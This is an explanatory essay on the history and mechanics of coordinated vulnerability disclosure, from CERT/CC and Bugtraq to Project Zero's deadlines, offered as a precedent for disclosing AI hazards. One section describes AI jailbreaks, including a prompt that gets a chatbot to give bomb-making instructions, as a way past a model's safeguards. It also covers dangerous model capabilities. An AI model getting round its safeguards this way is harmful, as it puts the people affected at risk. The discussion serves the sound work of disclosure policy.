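# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure in computer security as a precedent for disclosing AI hazards

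## What is vulnerability disclosure, and why does it matter who decides?

A vulnerability is a weakness in software or hardware that lets someone break its security, for instance by reading private data or taking control of a machine. Vulnerability disclosure means telling the product's maker, its users or the public about such a weakness. Companies look for vulnerabilities in their own products, but outsiders also find them and must decide what to do with what they know. Over about three decades, the computer security community developed a procedure for this called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). The finder reports the flaw privately, the maker gets time to prepare a fix, and then the details become public. People who study artificial intelligence now face similar decisions about flaws, abilities and discoveries that could do harm, and they have borrowed heavily from this procedure.

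### A finder with an unpatched flaw

Suppose a researcher studying a popular home router discovers that one malformed message, sent over the internet, gives the sender full control of the device. The manufacturer does not know about the flaw. The researcher could publish the details that afternoon, which would warn the router's owners but also show attackers how to break in. She could also write to the manufacturer and wait, say nothing and hope that nobody else finds the flaw, or sell the information.

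Some brokers buy working attacks on unreported flaws and resell them to governments and private organisations without informing the maker, as the trade news site SecurityWeek reported in 2023. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, was advertising bounties of $20 million, while its competitor Crowdfense paid at most $3 million. Sellers give up any say over who uses the attack next, and attacks can leak even from a restricted market. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty to Selling Stolen Trade Secrets to Russian Broker*, Peter Williams stole at least eight attack components that his employer reserved for the US government and select allies, and sold them to a broker that names the Russian government among its customers. Williams was a thief rather than a finder, but his case shows that one employee can undo such a restriction. He received 87 months in prison,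 according to the department's *Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months for Selling Stolen Trade Secrets*.

In the field's terms, the researcher in this story is the *finder*, the person, team or AI system that discovers the flaw. The manufacturer is the *vendor*, whoever makes or maintains the product and can fix it, including volunteers who maintain free software and sell nothing. An *exploit* is code or a technique that takes advantage of a flaw, in this case the malformed message. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the flaw. *Understanding CVD*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the person or organisation that must then install the patch the *deployer*. CERT/CC is the standard example of a *coordinator*, a third party that passes reports between finders and vendors and helps set the publication date.

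An *embargo* is an agreed period in which those who know of a flaw keep it secret while vendors prepare fixes. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* defines it as an informal arrangement among peers that carries none of the legal penalties of a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and that any participant may leave at any time, for any reason. The main sanction is damage to reputation, and people who break an embargo may not be invited to join the next one.

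*Zero-day* is the least consistently defined of these terms. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three competing definitions each for a zero-day vulnerability, a zero-day exploit, and a zero-day attack. When the US government decides whether to keep or disclose a flaw, it counts the flaw as a zero-day if neither the vendor nor the public knows of it, so the router flaw already qualifies. The two more common definitions require a flaw to become public before the vendor knows of it or before a fix exists, so the router flaw would meet both if the researcher published today. All these definitions describe situations in which defenders lack a head start.

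### Three policies and three deciders

Under *non-disclosure*, whoever knows of the flaw keeps it from the public, sometimes because an NDA requires it, in the hope that attackers will not find it. CERT/CC, in *Disclosure Choices*, notes that data on the results are hard to find because the flaws stay out of view. Under *full disclosure*, the finder publishes all details without waiting for a fix, usually with exploit code. Its defenders argue that users can then protect themselves and press the vendor to act, and that other researchers can check the claim. But the router's owners have nothing to install on the day attackers learn the method. CVD combines secrecy and publication by keeping the flaw secret while the vendor works on a fix and publishing it afterwards. Disclosure can also be partial. A vendor can tell only its own customers, which rarely works for widely used software, or a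 finder can announce that a flaw exists and hold back the exploit code.

An older name for CVD was "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC and many other organisations dropped it because vendors called finders irresponsible for publishing without a patch, finders called vendors irresponsible for patching slowly, and using the term did nothing to resolve the disagreement. The quarrel over the name reflected years of public disputes about who should have the final say over disclosure.

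The policies differ in who decides. Under full disclosure the finder decides alone, and under non-disclosure the vendor usually does. CVD splits the decision between them and often brings in a coordinator. There is a simple mathematical reason to think that who decides matters even when the people involved are competent and mean well.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who can each take a step that affects everybody. Each cares only about the common good and estimates the step's value with some error. If the step is harmful, most of them will see this, but it will still happen if even one person misjudges it badly enough to go ahead. The person who acts is the most optimistic of the group, and the most optimistic of many estimates tends to be too high.

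The same thing happens at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the value of the goods. Economists call this the winner's curse. Adding people makes it worse because the highest estimate drifts further from the truth as a group grows, even though the average of many independent estimates improves. The improvement in the average is the usual argument for consulting widely.

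The formula takes one line. Let p be the chance that one person wrongly judges a harmful step to be good. That person holds back with probability 1 − p. If there are N people and their errors are independent, all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Now suppose that ten finders have each discovered the router flaw, and that publishing it immediately would do more harm than good. If each finder has a 10% chance of wrongly judging immediate publication to be best, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, even though none of them is reckless. With five finders the chance would be 41%, and with twenty it would be 88%. To reduce the risk for the group of ten to 10%, each finder would have to cut their chance of error to about 1%.

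Bostrom and colleagues also model where p comes from. They treat each person's estimate as the true value of the step plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, and the true value is −1, a single person wrongly takes the step about 16% of the time, and at least one of four people does so about half the time. At a true value of −3, even ten people produce a wrongful release only about 1% of the time. The curse is therefore worst for steps that are moderately bad. Nearly all honest finders can see when publishing a flaw would be plainly disastrous, but flaws on which sensible people disagree are fairly common.

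### What the 65% depends on

This result depends heavily on the finders making their errors independently. Finders read the same advisories and know the same stories about slow vendors, so they will often make the same mistake. If all ten err together or not at all, the risk for the group is 10%, the same as for one person. If their errors are partly shared, the risk is between 10% and 65%.

The calculation also requires that any one of the ten can act and that the others cannot stop it. This is nearly true of software flaws. In *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reminded US government agencies that anyone who holds vulnerability information can publish it at any time, without notice, though perhaps at some legal risk. CERT/CC likewise points out that a finder has no obligation to report a flaw to the vendor. Publication is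 also hard to reverse, because nobody can make attackers forget an exploit.

The number of people who know about the same flaw at the same time is not always ten. If only one person discovers it, N is 1 and there is no curse. There is also no curse when publication would do good, because a larger group then only makes it more likely that someone publishes.

Finally, the formula describes people who act on their own estimates without considering the others' judgment. A more reflective finder who wanted to publish would treat the silence of nine equally competent people who had looked at the same facts as some evidence that she had misjudged. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious people should be in a simple case, where good and bad steps are equally likely and each person's error is about as large as the typical stakes. A person acting alone should go ahead whenever their estimate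 is above zero. With two people, the threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, to 1.

Few people can do that calculation for a real flaw, as "The Unilateralist's Curse" acknowledges. Its general advice, the principle of conformity, is that people in this position should lower their chance of acting alone until the group no longer errs in one direction. They can do this by sharing their reasoning, adjusting their own estimates as above, or leaving the decision to a group or an institution while keeping their own opinion. CVD mostly leaves the decision to an institution. A finder may think the vendor is lazy and the embargo is pointless but still keep to the agreed date.

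Sharing the reasoning is risky when the subject is a secret, because everyone the finder consults could also publish it. The discussion may improve each person's judgement (a lower p), but it also enlarges the group (a higher N). CERT/CC has a similar worry about embargoes. It recommends involving the fewest participants who can deal with the flaw, and warns that larger groups and longer embargoes fail more often.

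### When one party can block publication

The same calculation applies when every party has a veto. Suppose publication would do good, but ten parties must all agree to it and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one blocks it is again 65%, and now the most pessimistic party decides. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling, and they cite the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example.

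In computer security, the vendor usually holds the veto over disclosure. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a taxonomy on the blog of the disclose.io project, describes "discretionary" disclosure, in which the finder reports privately and the vendor alone decides whether the flaw is made public. Most bug bounty programmes, which pay finders for their reports, still require this. If the vendor ignores the report, the flaw can stay both secret and unfixed, leaving the router's owners exposed to the next person who finds it. The one party that can block disclosure may not be neutral, because a vendor saves money and embarrassment by keeping quiet. That makes the error more likely than the formula suggests for people who care only about the common good.

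Governments now advise against this kind of veto. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners, advises vendors against blanket NDAs. It also advises against silent fixes, in which a vendor repairs a flaw without telling anyone. Users are much less likely to install an update if they haven't been told what it is for.

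An embargo with a fixed end therefore guards against both errors, because it restrains the most eager publisher until that date and keeps the most reluctant vendor from delaying publication beyond it. CERT/CC's principles require an unambiguous end date and forbid repeated extensions that would delay publication indefinitely. Many finders go further and announce a disclosure deadline, when they will publish whether or not a fix exists. This deadline changes the vendor's incentives as well as the finder's own choice.

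How much weight the curse deserves is disputed. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that, judging by history, it is far from clear that conformity would have done good. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he should not. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, cites this concession and argues that acting alone has mostly turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that people in the past may have been far too deferential, so that the curse happened to push them in a useful direction. Neither side has a proper count of cases. For security flaws, the general record of mavericks matters less than whether a given publication helps attackers more than defenders.

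### Three AI hazards

That question now comes up for AI systems, about three rather different things.

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a hobbyist might discover that pasting a certain paragraph in front of a question makes a chatbot give bomb-making instructions that it would otherwise refuse to give. A jailbreak that works across a wide range of harmful requests is called *universal*. Jailbreaks are the AI hazard most like a software vulnerability, because each has a finder and a vendor that can try to block it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) place jailbreaks in a broader class of AI flaws, meaning any condition or behaviour of an AI system that violates a safety, security or use policy. They found that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to report such flaws, and that many jailbreaks end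 up on social media instead.

A *dangerous capability* is something a model can do that would seriously help an attacker, or that its developer cannot reliably contain. A company might test a new model before release and learn that it can break into corporate networks without human help. Here the finder and the vendor may be the same company, and the model may be working as its makers intended. In an early case involving a much milder ability, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of mass-produced fake news, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) recounts that two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version, partly to show that holding back was futile. OpenAI could delay its own release but could not stop others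 from publishing similar models.

A *hazardous finding* is a research result whose publication could enable serious harm. Imagine a team that uses an AI model to study viruses and learns which mutations would let a deadly one spread through the air. The team can report this to a government or a colleague, but the human body has no vendor who could issue a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses, such as HIV, are very difficult to vaccinate against, so publishing how to make such a pathogen helps defenders much less.

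## How did the security community move from public disputes to deadlines?

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet. By a common estimate it disabled about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the network. Administrators at several universities worked out how to stop the worm, but they had no central body through which to warn everyone else. The US government then funded one at Carnegie Mellon University, called CERT/CC, which O'Reilly's *CERT’s Current Process* traces to that outbreak.

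### CERT/CC and the Bugtraq list

People soon began reporting flaws to CERT/CC. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) wrote in his monthly newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that CERT/CC checked each report, alerted the vendor, and published the details once a fix was available. A vendor could therefore keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it, and Schneier wrote that many flaws stayed open for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish. Schneier favoured full disclosure, but others also complained about the secrecy. In Government Technology's *CERT Crafts New Policy for Publishing Software Flaws*, Russ Cooper, who ran a mailing list on Windows security, described a constant belief that CERT/CC knew of flaws and told only the vendors.

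The advisories that did come out gave little detail. Many versions of Unix shared old code, so one bug could affect products from a dozen vendors. In *Pro Disclosure*, Corey (1994) agreed with another administrator that CERT/CC's advisories named a program and listed the vendors that had patches, but left people using other vendors' systems unable to tell whether they were at risk. He often finished reading an advisory still wondering what the bug was.

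Corey was writing on Bugtraq, a mailing list Scott Chasin started in November 1993. Synack's *From subversives to CEOs* describes it as an informal public venue where anyone interested in security could share flaws and discuss how to fix them. Subscribers could post full details whether or not the vendor had replied. One subscriber hoped that the time between finding a bug and getting it widely fixed might fall from years to months. Simmons (1994) granted in the same thread that CERT/CC was still worth having because it did a different job.

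### The case for publishing, and its weak evidence

Rauch (1999), in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, explained the reasoning behind the list. He was a founder of SecurityFocus, which by then hosted Bugtraq. Critics wanted finders to report flaws privately to the vendor, but Rauch thought they wrongly assumed that no one else knew about the flaw. He argued that the honest person who reports a flaw is often not the first to find it, and attackers may have had an exploit for months or years. Even when the finder is first, exploits often surface while the vendor is still working on a patch, and an administrator who knows about the flaw can at least switch off the affected service. Rauch also thought that programmers learned from published mistakes such as buffer overruns, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. He claimed that new exploits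 of this kind had fallen from about ten a week to very few.

He admitted that full disclosure gives dangerous code to careless people, and that it is hard to say what would have happened without it. For reassurance, he pointed to a recently published exploit for IIS, Microsoft's web server. Millions of machines were vulnerable, but attackers hit relatively few. This evidence stopped being reassuring in July 2001, when a worm called Code Red used a buffer overrun in IIS to infect hundreds of thousands of machines.

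Rauch's description of how people behaved has held up better. Bugtraq encouraged posters to notify the vendor first, and many published only after the vendor had been given a chance to fix the problem. So "full disclosure", as its supporters practised it, often included a period of private reporting. The community had not settled how long that period should last, who could end it, or whether the finder should publish working exploit code afterwards.

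The last of these caused the most anger. In July 2000 Marcus Ranum, the founder of a security company, told a conference that full disclosure was creating armies of "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who run other people's tools. In *CERT to disclose software flaws*, Lemos (2000) contrasted this with the view of Elias Levy, Bugtraq's moderator, who said that some vendors would not try to fix a problem without proof that someone could exploit it.

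### Five days and forty-five days

Two written rules appeared in October 2000, one from a finder and one from CERT/CC.

*Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000), written by a researcher with the pseudonym rain forest puppy, gave vendors five working days to answer a finder's email. They did not have to fix anything in that time. A vendor that replied, sent an update at least every five days and gave sensible reasons for delay could expect the finder to wait. If the vendor went silent, the finder could publish. The finder was expected to help the vendor reproduce the problem, and the vendor was expected to credit the finder by name. The policy discouraged payment, since a demand for money could look like extortion. The arrangement depended on the finder's freedom to publish at once, and rain forest puppy told vendors that wanted more than five days that they were not technically entitled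 to any.

In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Hernan (2000) announced on Bugtraq that from 9 October, CERT/CC would publish flaws 45 days after they were reported to it, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Luening (2000), in *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches*, noted that CERT/CC had not previously disclosed unfixed flaws.

CERT/CC (2000) thought 45 days was already a tough deadline for a large organisation and that a shorter one would not realistically help. It would publish sooner if attackers were using the flaw, and later if the repair meant changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It decided to stop staying silent about unfixed flaws partly because people who discovered them were already publishing them to coerce vendors. It said these people often felt they had no other choice without responsible disclosure by a qualified body.

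CERT/CC still refused to publish exploit code because, in its experience, the people who could benefit from published exploits were few compared with the people whom attackers would harm with them. Levy called the policy a step in the right direction anyway, according to Government Technology, and noted that three of the last four CERT/CC advisories had sent readers to his company's site for more information. Allan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, objected that the "bad guys" did not need 45 days. A quarter of a century later, CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still gives 45 days as the default.

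### "Information anarchy"

The argument resumed the following year after a series of worms. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, accused the security community of supplying the blueprints for Code Red, Nimda and three others (Culp, 2001). All five exploited flaws for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions. Some used the same file names and exploit code as the instructions, so their writers had almost certainly copied them.

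Culp then argued that publication did not bring its supposed benefits. Administrators need the patch, he said, but not an explanation of the flaw, just as a person with a headache can take aspirin without knowing how to cause one. Publication had also failed to frighten users into protecting themselves. Patches had been available before the worms appeared, in some cases for a year, but few people had installed them. He warned that if openness about flaws inevitably led to attacks, vendors would have to find other ways to protect their customers.

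If vendors had already released fixes, requiring finders to wait for a fix would not have kept the exploit code from the worms' writers. Finders would have had to withhold that code permanently, or users would have had to install patches faster. A few months later, Christey and Wysopal (2002) offered a third explanation in a proposed standard, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. They thought Code Red and Nimda had succeeded largely because so many machines were running network services that their owners did not need, or had poor security settings. Culp had a good argument against publishing ready-made attacks, but a much weaker one against publishing an unfixed flaw after a deadline.

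Most of the replies, such as Redmond Channel Partner's *Those Pesky Whistle Blowers* (2002), said that vendors lacked an incentive to fix flaws quietly. Culp had compared people who published exploits to people shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema, and Schneier replied that there really was a fire. Like Levy, Schneier thought that vendors would not take a flaw seriously without demonstration code, and he added that such code let outsiders check that a patch worked.

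Culp and Schneier both conceded a good deal. When Lemos (2001) pressed Culp in *Security woes* on what he wanted, Culp asked only for self-restraint. He opposed laws against posting exploit code, expected worms to continue in smaller numbers, and accepted that vendors, including Microsoft, had to write better software. Schneier agreed that distributing easy-to-use attack tools was irresponsible and possibly criminal. He also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody could easily fix, such as air traffic control. For ordinary software, he wanted the finder to give the vendor a few weeks' notice and then publish on schedule.

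By this time Microsoft was proposing a 30-day period of secrecy, so the two sides differed little on timing. They still disagreed about exploit code and about who should get reports early. CERT/CC was giving paying subscribers immediate access to reports it kept from the public for 45 days, and Schneier worried about creating a privileged group of insiders.

### A standard nobody could agree to

Christey, of the research organisation Mitre, and Wysopal, of the security firm @stake, tried to write this near-agreement down. In February 2002 they submitted their draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. The draft divided the life of a flaw into seven phases, from its accidental creation to the follow-up after a fix, and assigned duties in them to vendors, reporters, coordinators, customers and the wider security community. It required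 vendors to make reporting easy and to accept reports from people who were not their customers, because a finder who could not reach the vendor would be likely to skip the rest of the process.

Under the draft, vendors would acknowledge a report within seven days, and finders would withhold the details for 30 days. McWilliams (2002) reported in *Security Bug Disclosure Standard Dead In The Water* that many researchers and vendors already worked this way. Even so, the two men withdrew the draft on 18 March, after only about a month, when IETF members objected that it dealt with human behaviour rather than technical protocols.

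Others disliked the content. Georgi Guninski, a Bulgarian researcher who had once given Microsoft 24 hours' notice of a flaw in its web browser, argued that vendors could use a standard to call finders irresponsible and distract from their own faulty products. His worry was reasonable, given that the acknowledgements listed the security chiefs of Microsoft and Oracle. Finders who agreed to the 30 days would also have given up the power to publish early without any proof that vendors would do what they had promised in return.

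In July 2002 a group of Bugtraq readers who disliked its moderation opened a freer list called Full-Disclosure. Subscribers often posted unpatched flaws there with exploit code, especially in the early years, when most vendors still had no process for handling reports. Other researchers punished unresponsive vendors with a "month of bugs", publishing one flaw a day. H. D. Moore started the practice with web browsers in 2006.

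### Vendors call their lawyers

Vendors could also make publication legally risky for researchers. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 restricted tools and research that defeated copy protection. Schneier reported that Niels Ferguson had found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting digital video but withheld it for fear of prosecution, and that Intel had dismissed the attack as theoretical. Without the details, buyers could not judge who was right.

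The best-known confrontation came in July 2005. Michael Lynn worked for Internet Security Systems (ISS) and planned to show the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas that an attacker could run code on Cisco's routers, which carried much of the internet's traffic. Cisco had already fixed the flaw he used but still had workers tear his slides out of the printed proceedings, and ISS withdrew the talk. Lynn resigned and gave it anyway. Cisco and ISS went to court, and the next day he accepted an injunction barring him from presenting the material again.

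By then the audience had heard him, and copies of the slides were spreading online. Cisco had drawn far more attention to the flaw than a conference talk normally would. Lynn had lost his job and faced a lawsuit, even though a patch was available. The dispute produced no timetable for disclosure, but it made legal threats look like a poor way to keep a flaw secret. Some vendors later began promising in writing not to sue researchers who followed stated rules, a promise now known as safe harbour.

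### From "responsible" to "coordinated"

On 5 June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a security engineer at Google, told Microsoft that a web page could take control of Windows XP through its help system. He asked Microsoft to commit to fixing the flaw within 60 days and did not get that commitment. Five days after his report, he published the details and exploit code on the Full-Disclosure mailing list. Attackers were using the flaw within the week, and Microsoft released a patch in mid-July.

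Microsoft and its supporters could point to the customers attacked before the patch, while Ormandy's defenders could reply that it arrived about five weeks after publication, well within the 60 days he had asked for. One case cannot show whether Microsoft would have been as quick without the pressure. Google and Microsoft both changed their positions within weeks. Ormandy and six colleagues at Google proposed a general limit of about 60 days for fixing critical flaws in widely used software. Two days later, Microsoft announced that it would replace the term "responsible disclosure" with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure."

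When it adopted the new name, Microsoft accepted that finder and vendor might have to publish before a patch was ready if attacks had begun. It did not accept a fixed deadline, and still thought finders should normally wait for the fix, however long that took. Weeks later the Zero Day Initiative, a company programme that bought flaws from researchers and reported them to vendors, set a six-month deadline.

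Microsoft's original meaning of "coordinated disclosure" still causes confusion. Google Project Zero (2019), explaining its own policy, described coordinated disclosure as a model in which the vendor always sets the date, and presented deadlines as the alternative. But CERT/CC and most other organisations now count a private report with a deadline as one form of CVD.

### Ninety days, and then fourteen more

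In 2014, Google founded Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used products, including those of Google's competitors. Every report came with a 90-day deadline. According to Project Zero, its researchers had previously let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade, but many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed. The team considered 90 days ambitious, fair and realistically achievable, but did not claim to have derived the number from data.

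Project Zero also argued that publishing an unfixed flaw does not put users in much danger. A modern attack usually chains several flaws together, and a Project Zero report typically describes only one of them. The team argued that attackers skilled enough to build the rest of the chain could have found another flaw anyway. This is Google's assessment of its own policy, and it applies less well to flaws that are easy to exploit alone. The team acknowledged that some attackers wait for such flaws.

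In January 2015, Microsoft asked Google to withhold details of a Windows flaw until Microsoft released its next monthly update, two days after Google's 90-day deadline. Google published at the deadline anyway. Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, protested publicly that Google was trying to catch Microsoft out at the expense of its customers. He had a strong case, since nobody gained much from publishing two days earlier. But if Google had waived the deadline for Microsoft, other large vendors could have negotiated it too.

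The following month Project Zero made a concession that didn't require negotiating each case. A vendor that committed to releasing a patch within 14 days after the deadline would get those extra days before the flaw was made public. According to figures Project Zero later published, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days between February 2015 and July 2025, and another 238 within the grace period. The remaining 60 became public without a patch. Subtracting these figures from the team's lifetime totals leaves 204 flaws from before the change, of which 35 became public unpatched, or 17% compared with 3% afterwards. About 15% of the later flaws still missed the original 90 days, but the grace period covered four-fifths of these, so it explains most of the fall.

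Vendors could believe Google's threat to publish because Google rarely made exceptions. It had extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases, including the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which vendors had 216 days to fix.

### What went into the standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set standards for handling vulnerabilities, which the IETF draft had failed to do. ISO/IEC 30111, published in 2013, covers how vendors investigate and repair flaws internally. ISO/IEC 29147, published in 2014, covers how they receive reports and publish advisories. Katie Moussouris, who had worked on the renaming at Microsoft, helped edit both. Many of the standards' recommendations were familiar from 2002, including an easily found contact point, prompt acknowledgement and a role for coordinators.

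By then large vendors had built security response teams, so the standards could describe work that many companies were already doing. Neither standard sets a deadline for producing a fix. Finders continued to set deadlines themselves, and Project Zero announced its 90-day deadline a few months after ISO/IEC 29147 appeared.

Company policies combine the two. Rapid7's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy* cites both standards alongside the practice of CERT/CC, Google and the Zero Day Initiative, and sets its own deadline at about 60 days. modzero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019) allows 90 days but calls for immediate publication if the vendor ignores repeated messages for the first 14 days, much as rain forest puppy would have done after five days. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* calls 45 to 90 days the normal range.

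### After the patch, and before it

Project Zero later changed its rule to allow for the time users take to install patches. Publishing the details on the day a patch is released helps attackers target people who haven't installed it yet. In 2021 the team moved to a "90+30" rule. If the vendor releases a fix within 90 days, the details stay private until 30 days after its release. Project Zero declined to wait longer because attackers can quickly work out what a patch repairs by studying it, while defenders seldom have the resources to do the same and want the information. Using the 14-day grace period doesn't extend the final date, so the details still come out by day 120.

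In July 2025 Tim Willis of Project Zero announced a trial called Reporting Transparency. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the names of the vendor and product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. It would still release no technical details before the deadline. The trial is aimed at products built from other companies' parts, such as a phone that contains another firm's chip. The chip maker may have a fix ready long before the phone maker puts it into an update, and Willis wanted the phone maker to know to ask for it.

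Rain forest puppy had rejected this kind of partial notice in 2000. He believed that once the public heard a problem existed, other researchers were just as likely to find it and might not follow the same rules. Willis replied to the general worry by noting that everyone now expects complex software to contain flaws, so an attacker learns very little from hearing that a particular product has one. That argument is weaker the more easily an attacker can search the named product.

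In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked the added pressure on vendors but feared that a notice that doesn't indicate severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google is not a neutral finder, because it benefits when its reports reduce confidence in competitors' products. A commenter replied that half of the flaws then listed under the new policy were in Google's own products.

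## How does a coordinated disclosure work when many vendors are affected?

The deadlines described so far mostly concern one finder and one vendor. But vendors build products with other companies' code and follow shared technical standards, so a single flaw can require patches from hundreds of vendors. The steps are the same as with one vendor, but more people have to keep the flaw secret, and more of them want a say in the disclosure date.

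### One flaw and one vendor

In *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, CERT/CC describes disclosure as a process in which everyone who knows of a flaw keeps asking two questions: what should I do about it, and who else needs to know, and when? The process ends when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". The router flaw from the start of this account would go through these stages:

- **Discovery.** The researcher finds the malformed message that takes over the router. As far as she can tell, nobody else knows.
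- **Reporting.** She tells the manufacturer how to reproduce the attack and proposes a publication date. CERT/CC calls the person who does this the *reporter*, who is usually also the finder. If the manufacturer has no contact address or does not reply, she can go to a coordinator, who then knows too.
- **Validation.** The manufacturer's security team tries the attack. Some reports fail here because they are too vague to reproduce.
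- **Triage**, which CERT/CC calls prioritisation. The team ranks the flaw against the others waiting for attention, since it rarely has time to fix everything at once.
- **Fix.** Engineers write and test a patch, and the researcher checks that it stops her attack. By now the secret has spread to developers, testers and whoever is drafting the announcement.
- **Publication.** The manufacturer releases the patch with a public notice called an *advisory*, and the researcher may publish her own. The router's owners and any attackers who didn't already know find out together.
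- **Deployment.** Owners install the patch. Each router stays vulnerable until its owner does so.

The owners of affected machines learn of the flaw last, although they are often the only people who can remove it. The flaw therefore usually has to be published, even when everyone would prefer secrecy. A company that runs its software on its own servers can sometimes fix a flaw before the public hears of it, but a router manufacturer usually needs its customers to act.

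### Identifiers, scores and advisories

In the 1990s, vendors and makers of security tools each used their own names for flaws, so an administrator reading two advisories could not easily tell whether they described the same one. In 1999 Mitre launched Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each flaw one identifier. An identifier consists of a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2014-0160 for Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. Mitre authorises other organisations, including many large vendors, to assign identifiers themselves. They often assign one during the embargo so that everyone involved can use it from the start.

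Coordinated disclosure depends on people knowing about each other's reports. More than one finder discovered Heartbleed, and it received a second identifier that was later retracted. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* attributes this partly to the complexity of the disclosure process.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. It is maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. Under version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the basic score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. The first part measures how easy the attack is. The router attack works over the internet (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77), no account on the device (0.85) and no action by the owner (0.85):

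Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The second part measures the damage. An attacker who controls the router can read its data, alter it and shut the device down. Each of these total losses counts as 0.56, and the formula combines them so that further losses add less and less:

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87

The total is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8, in the "critical" band. If the attacker had to be on the same local network as the router, the score would fall to 8.8. Version 4.0, released in 2023, replaced this formula with a table based on experts' comparisons of different flaws.

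According to the security company PortSwigger, FIRST's guidelines for cases with several parties recommend that everyone involved help the others judge severity, and suggest CVSS as one way to do it. But the basic CVSS score measures what an attacker can do to one vulnerable system, not how many such systems exist or how hard they are to repair. For example, Meltdown, a processor flaw that kept much of the industry busy for months, received a score of 5.6, or "medium", in the US government's vulnerability database.

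### Who needs a patch, and who gets told

Suppose the manufacturer discovers that the flaw is in a free software library it copied into the router. The library's maintainers have to write the fix, and then every vendor that uses the library has to add the fix to its own products. CERT/CC calls this a *vertical* supply chain. For instance, a fix for a flaw in an Android component might have had to go from the component's developer to Google, then to the phone maker, and then to the mobile network before it reached a phone. Each step makes the fix less likely to arrive in time, or at all.

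In a *horizontal* case, many vendors have made the same mistake in their own code, perhaps because they followed a faulty standard or copied the same tutorial example. Each vendor has to write its own patch, and other vendors may depend on it. In 2002, researchers found such flaws in products that used SNMP, a standard for managing network equipment. CERT/CC still counts that case among the most complex it has handled. In another horizontal case, more than 23,000 Android apps failed to secure their connections properly, and CERT/CC dealt with thousands of vendors.

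A coordinator decides whom to tell based on who has to act first. According to CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy*, those who must write the original fix usually hear early because everyone else is waiting for them. Vendors that only need to include the fix can hear later, and so can deployers. Some large service providers may hear early if they can protect themselves without a patch, or if an attack on them could stop the patch from reaching others.

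This rule is sensible but leaves a lot to the coordinator's judgement. CERT/CC offers no general criteria for giving one service provider advance notice but not its competitor. It also says that a coordinator will almost certainly either miss a vendor or keep some vendors waiting for others. Sometimes there is no obvious vendor to tell. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes a weakness shared by a very broad class of machine-learning systems, where CERT/CC could not identify everyone who had built such a system. For AI flaws more generally, Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving reports do not pass them on by default, so the finder has to contact each developer.

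### The arithmetic of a leak

Each organisation that learns of the flaw could leak it, so the formula for the unilateralist's curse applies again, with leaking in place of publishing. In CERT/CC's example, each party has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking, so ten parties keep the secret about 99% of the time, a hundred about 90%, and a thousand about 37%. The 1 in 1,000 figure is illustrative, because nobody has good measurements of the true rate.

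A disclosure can involve more than a thousand vendors. CERT/CC notified 1,643 of them about flaws in Log4j, a logging component found in a huge amount of software. The main flaw was already public by then, so those vendors were not all under embargo, but a coordinator who wanted to warn them all in advance would have needed an embargo of that size.

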